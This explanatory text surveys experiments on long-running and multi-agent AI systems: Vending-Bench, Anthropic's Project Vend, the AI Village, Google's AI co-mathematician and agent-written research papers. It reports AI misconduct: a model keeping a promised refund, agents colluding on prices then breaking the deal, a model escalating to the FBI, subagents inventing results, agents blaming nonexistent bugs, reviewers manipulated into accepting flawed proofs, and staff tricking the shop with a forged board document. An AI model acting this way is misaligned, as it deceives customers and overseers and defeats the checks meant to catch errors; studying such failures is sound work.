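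In the earlier calculations, dividing a task helped mainly when a check could detect failed parts. Without tests, the only check may be another agent's opinion. The length of an open-ended task is also harder to determine, because a person could work on attendance for a week or a year without finishing.

### A vending machine run by one agent

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a business in which each decision is easy but it is hard to keep making sensible ones. An AI agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers on the web, orders by email, waits for deliveries, sets prices and collects the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the choice of products, the season and the weather. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

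A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours. The subagent that stocked the machine only stood in for a human worker, so the benchmark didn't test whether a hierarchy helps.

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. But it sold nothing in its worst run.

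Runs usually went wrong in the same way. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the subagent to stock them. This caused an error because the delivery came later in the day. A person would have waited or checked the inventory again. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided the business had failed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. After a similar mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions in text instead of calling its tools.

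Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full context window explained these breakdowns. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled this window by day 51 on average but kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, more than three weeks before its window was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window.

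The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context on day 111, and excluding it raises the correlation to 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that a full context causes failure, since a model that writes more text per simulated day fills its context and stops selling in fewer days. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after they had begun to lose their oldest messages, so forgetting may have contributed. The run records are better evidence. They show agents misinterpreting a delivery and then basing later actions on the mistake, which can happen at any context length.

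### Current results and competing agents

These breakdowns occurred in models from early 2025. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores the agent by its final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark's rules, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. The table shows the top leaderboard scores, each averaged over five single-agent runs.

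| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |

These models apparently no longer collapse. GPT-6 Astra's margin of error would be at least $3,900 if even one of its five runs had ended with an empty account, but it is smaller than that, and the other four models' margins are also too small for any run to have ended that way. But the agents still aren't very good at business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

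A simulated year also takes a person far less than a year of work. The person in the 2025 experiment completed 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace, a year would take about 27 hours. The newer version is harder and might take longer, but it would probably take days rather than months.

The final balance doesn't show whether the agent interpreted its goal acceptably. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". The model's instructions emphasised profit, and the benchmark rewarded the decision.

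*AutoVend* (2026) mentions a multi-agent variant, the Arena, in which several agents each run one machine and compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The article puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, which is exactly its leaderboard score for running a machine alone, so the figure may come from the wrong test. The Arena shows how agents react to rivals but gives no evidence about whether a team could run one business better than a single agent.

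### A manager for the shopkeeper

A second agent with a separate context seems useful when an agent wrongly believes its business has closed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried this in a real shop. In the first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

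For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave Claudius better tools and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius reported to it in a chat channel and needed its approval for financial decisions. The table shows what changed after Anthropic added the manager.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
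| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager reduced the two problems that Anthropic had most wanted it to fix, but much of the generosity shifted to refunds and credits, which gave up the full price, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. The manager turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight for every one it refused. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

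Weeks with losses became rare, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager. It gives more credit to procedures and tools, all of which a single agent could use. Claudius now had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Payment links let Claudius collect money before it ordered anything, and better instructions reduced unwise discounts.

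Adding a specialist agent worked better than adding a manager. Anthropic assigned orders for custom clothing and other merchandise to a third agent, Clothius, which had its own design tools and made a profit on many products. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The manager, by contrast, ran on the same model as Claudius and was supposed to judge the same decisions. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both agents were ready to agree. They backed out only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

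Project Vend can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and employees grew tired of trying to trick the shop. Anthropic also never ran the improved shop without a manager for comparison. But the figures for discounts and refunds show that this manager was a poor check on Claudius.

Wall Street Journal reporters then tested the shop in their newsroom. According to an account republished by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing purposes". The reporters later presented a forged document in which the company's board suspended the manager's authority. The manager discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything became free again. A hierarchy gives manipulators an extra target, because whoever convinces the manager also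 controls the agents under it.

Andon Labs has nevertheless kept the structure. Fortune (2026) reports that each of its real businesses, which include a café and a shop, has a lead agent with subagents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. This divides the work by function, as with Clothius. Fortune does not compare this setup with a single agent.

### Sixteen agents in one chat

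In the AI Village, a project by the nonprofit AI Digest, many agents share a chat and pursue goals for days without a manager. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) covers four days in June when sixteen agents had to choose the hardest games they could beat and play them without code or solvers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.

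The agents interpreted the goal very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 began with Suspended, a notoriously hard text adventure, then switched and won twelve other games. Claude Haiku 4.5 had more than 13 wins, but in arithmetic and hangman. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed a victory in Hunt the Wumpus after an invalid command fired an arrow at random and it hit. The chat contained no score for determining which of these results counted.

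Several agents also wrongly attributed their lack of progress to faults in a website or their own software. DeepSeek-V3.2 attributed missed shots to the game's syntax when it had chosen the wrong rooms. Such explanations are hard to dismiss in general because some faults were real. A frozen computer kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from doing anything for most of a day, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent nine sessions on one game before it found a real bug and moved on.

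The chat helped in a few cases. GPT-5.2 relayed Gemini 2.5 Pro's calls for help until an administrator came. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited one of DeepSeek-V3.2's checklists with making it notice that it had left an important object behind. But DeepSeek-V3.2 produced so many checklists that most were noise, and an automated monitor told it six times to stop idling. Since each agent played its own games, the agents had little reason to divide work. The episode is better evidence about how a shared chat affects agents' attention than about whether it helps them complete longer tasks.

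### Mathematics with a chain of coordinators

The strongest result for hierarchy on research problems comes from Google. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user first agrees on a question and goals with a project coordinator. The project coordinator starts one or more workstreams for each goal. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which delegates literature searches, coding and proof attempts to subagents. All of them share a file system that keeps a record of failed attempts.

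The system enforces some checks in software. A coding subagent can't mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts the code. A workstream can't complete its report until every reviewer has approved it, and a workstream that gets stuck must display a warning to the user.

Epoch AI tested the system on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. A program can score each final answer, but the agents couldn't see the scores while they worked. Without human help, the system solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems (48%), the highest score at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%. If METR's average slope applied to these problems, this difference would correspond to a time horizon about five times as long.

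The two runs had very different resources, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch AI's standard scaffold, with a Python interpreter and a hard token limit. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem, literature search and no token limit. Zheng and colleagues say it probably cost more but give no figures. The co-mathematician's tools also account for some of its successes on the team's internal test problems. It solved one by writing a program around an existing library and another by finding the exact statements of published theorems. On a third problem, reviewers found errors in the theoretical part, which the agents then corrected. A single agent with the same tools and budget might have solved many of the same problems, but nobody has tested this.

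The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. One workstream tried to prove the statement and another tried to disprove it. A workstream coordinator was about to stop with a weaker result when a reviewer agent suggested a method for a full proof. A reviewer also found a gap in the resulting proof, and Lackenby realised he knew how to fill it. Some other users found the system less helpful.

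### Two rejected research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom and no right answer to find. They asked agents to write a paper on the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on these questions, and they graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers.

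An orchestrator running Claude Opus 4.8 led each project and could delegate to subagents. It had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate GPU credits. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they did none of the engineering.

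The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too quickly. The agent on the persona project had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours and argued that no good solution existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

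Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the outcome. A lack of criticism doesn't explain it either, because a reviewer subagent that saw only the finished paper raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The orchestrators responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach.

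Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, at a setting that also uses several agents. The model found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best candidate. The researchers also cite an AI Village experiment on training a model, where poor choice of data was again a main failure.

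Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. The reviewers' verdicts were clear enough that bias probably didn't determine the outcome. But the experiment had no single-agent version, so it can't show whether the hierarchy made the papers better or worse.

### Errors that managers and reviewers caught, missed or caused

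The hierarchies reduced errors that an agent could check against a record. In the research projects, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the orchestrator caught all five. The orchestrator had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents, unlike the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, which never checked each other's facts unprompted. Some of these catches only corrected errors that delegation had caused, because an agent that runs its own experiments has no subagent reports to rely on.

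Orchestration mostly didn't fix poor judgment. Seymour Cash could count discounts, but it was no better than Claudius at deciding which customers deserved leniency. The scaffold made it easy for the research orchestrators to start subagents that knew nothing about the failing approach, but they rarely did. As in the goal-drift experiments, agents mostly continued in the direction they had already taken. The orchestrators also stopped following instructions about exploration time and paper length. Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction for this, so delegating some of the work to subagents didn't protect the orchestrator's context well enough.

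The reviewers in Google's system also created new kinds of failure. Sometimes an agent can't repair a flawed proof but keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare. As with a false entry in shared memory, later agents have no reason to question the approved proof. In other cases, the agent and the reviewers never agree, and their reasoning becomes less grounded with each round. Users learned to recognise these "death spirals" and to trust the results less.

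Limiting the number of review rounds can stop a death spiral, and Anthropic ended most of the night-long chats with firmer instructions. False consensus is harder to prevent because it looks like success. On a software project, a failing test could expose the flaw. For an informal proof or a research paper, somebody who understands the subject has to read the work, and a project lasting several weeks may produce a lot of it.
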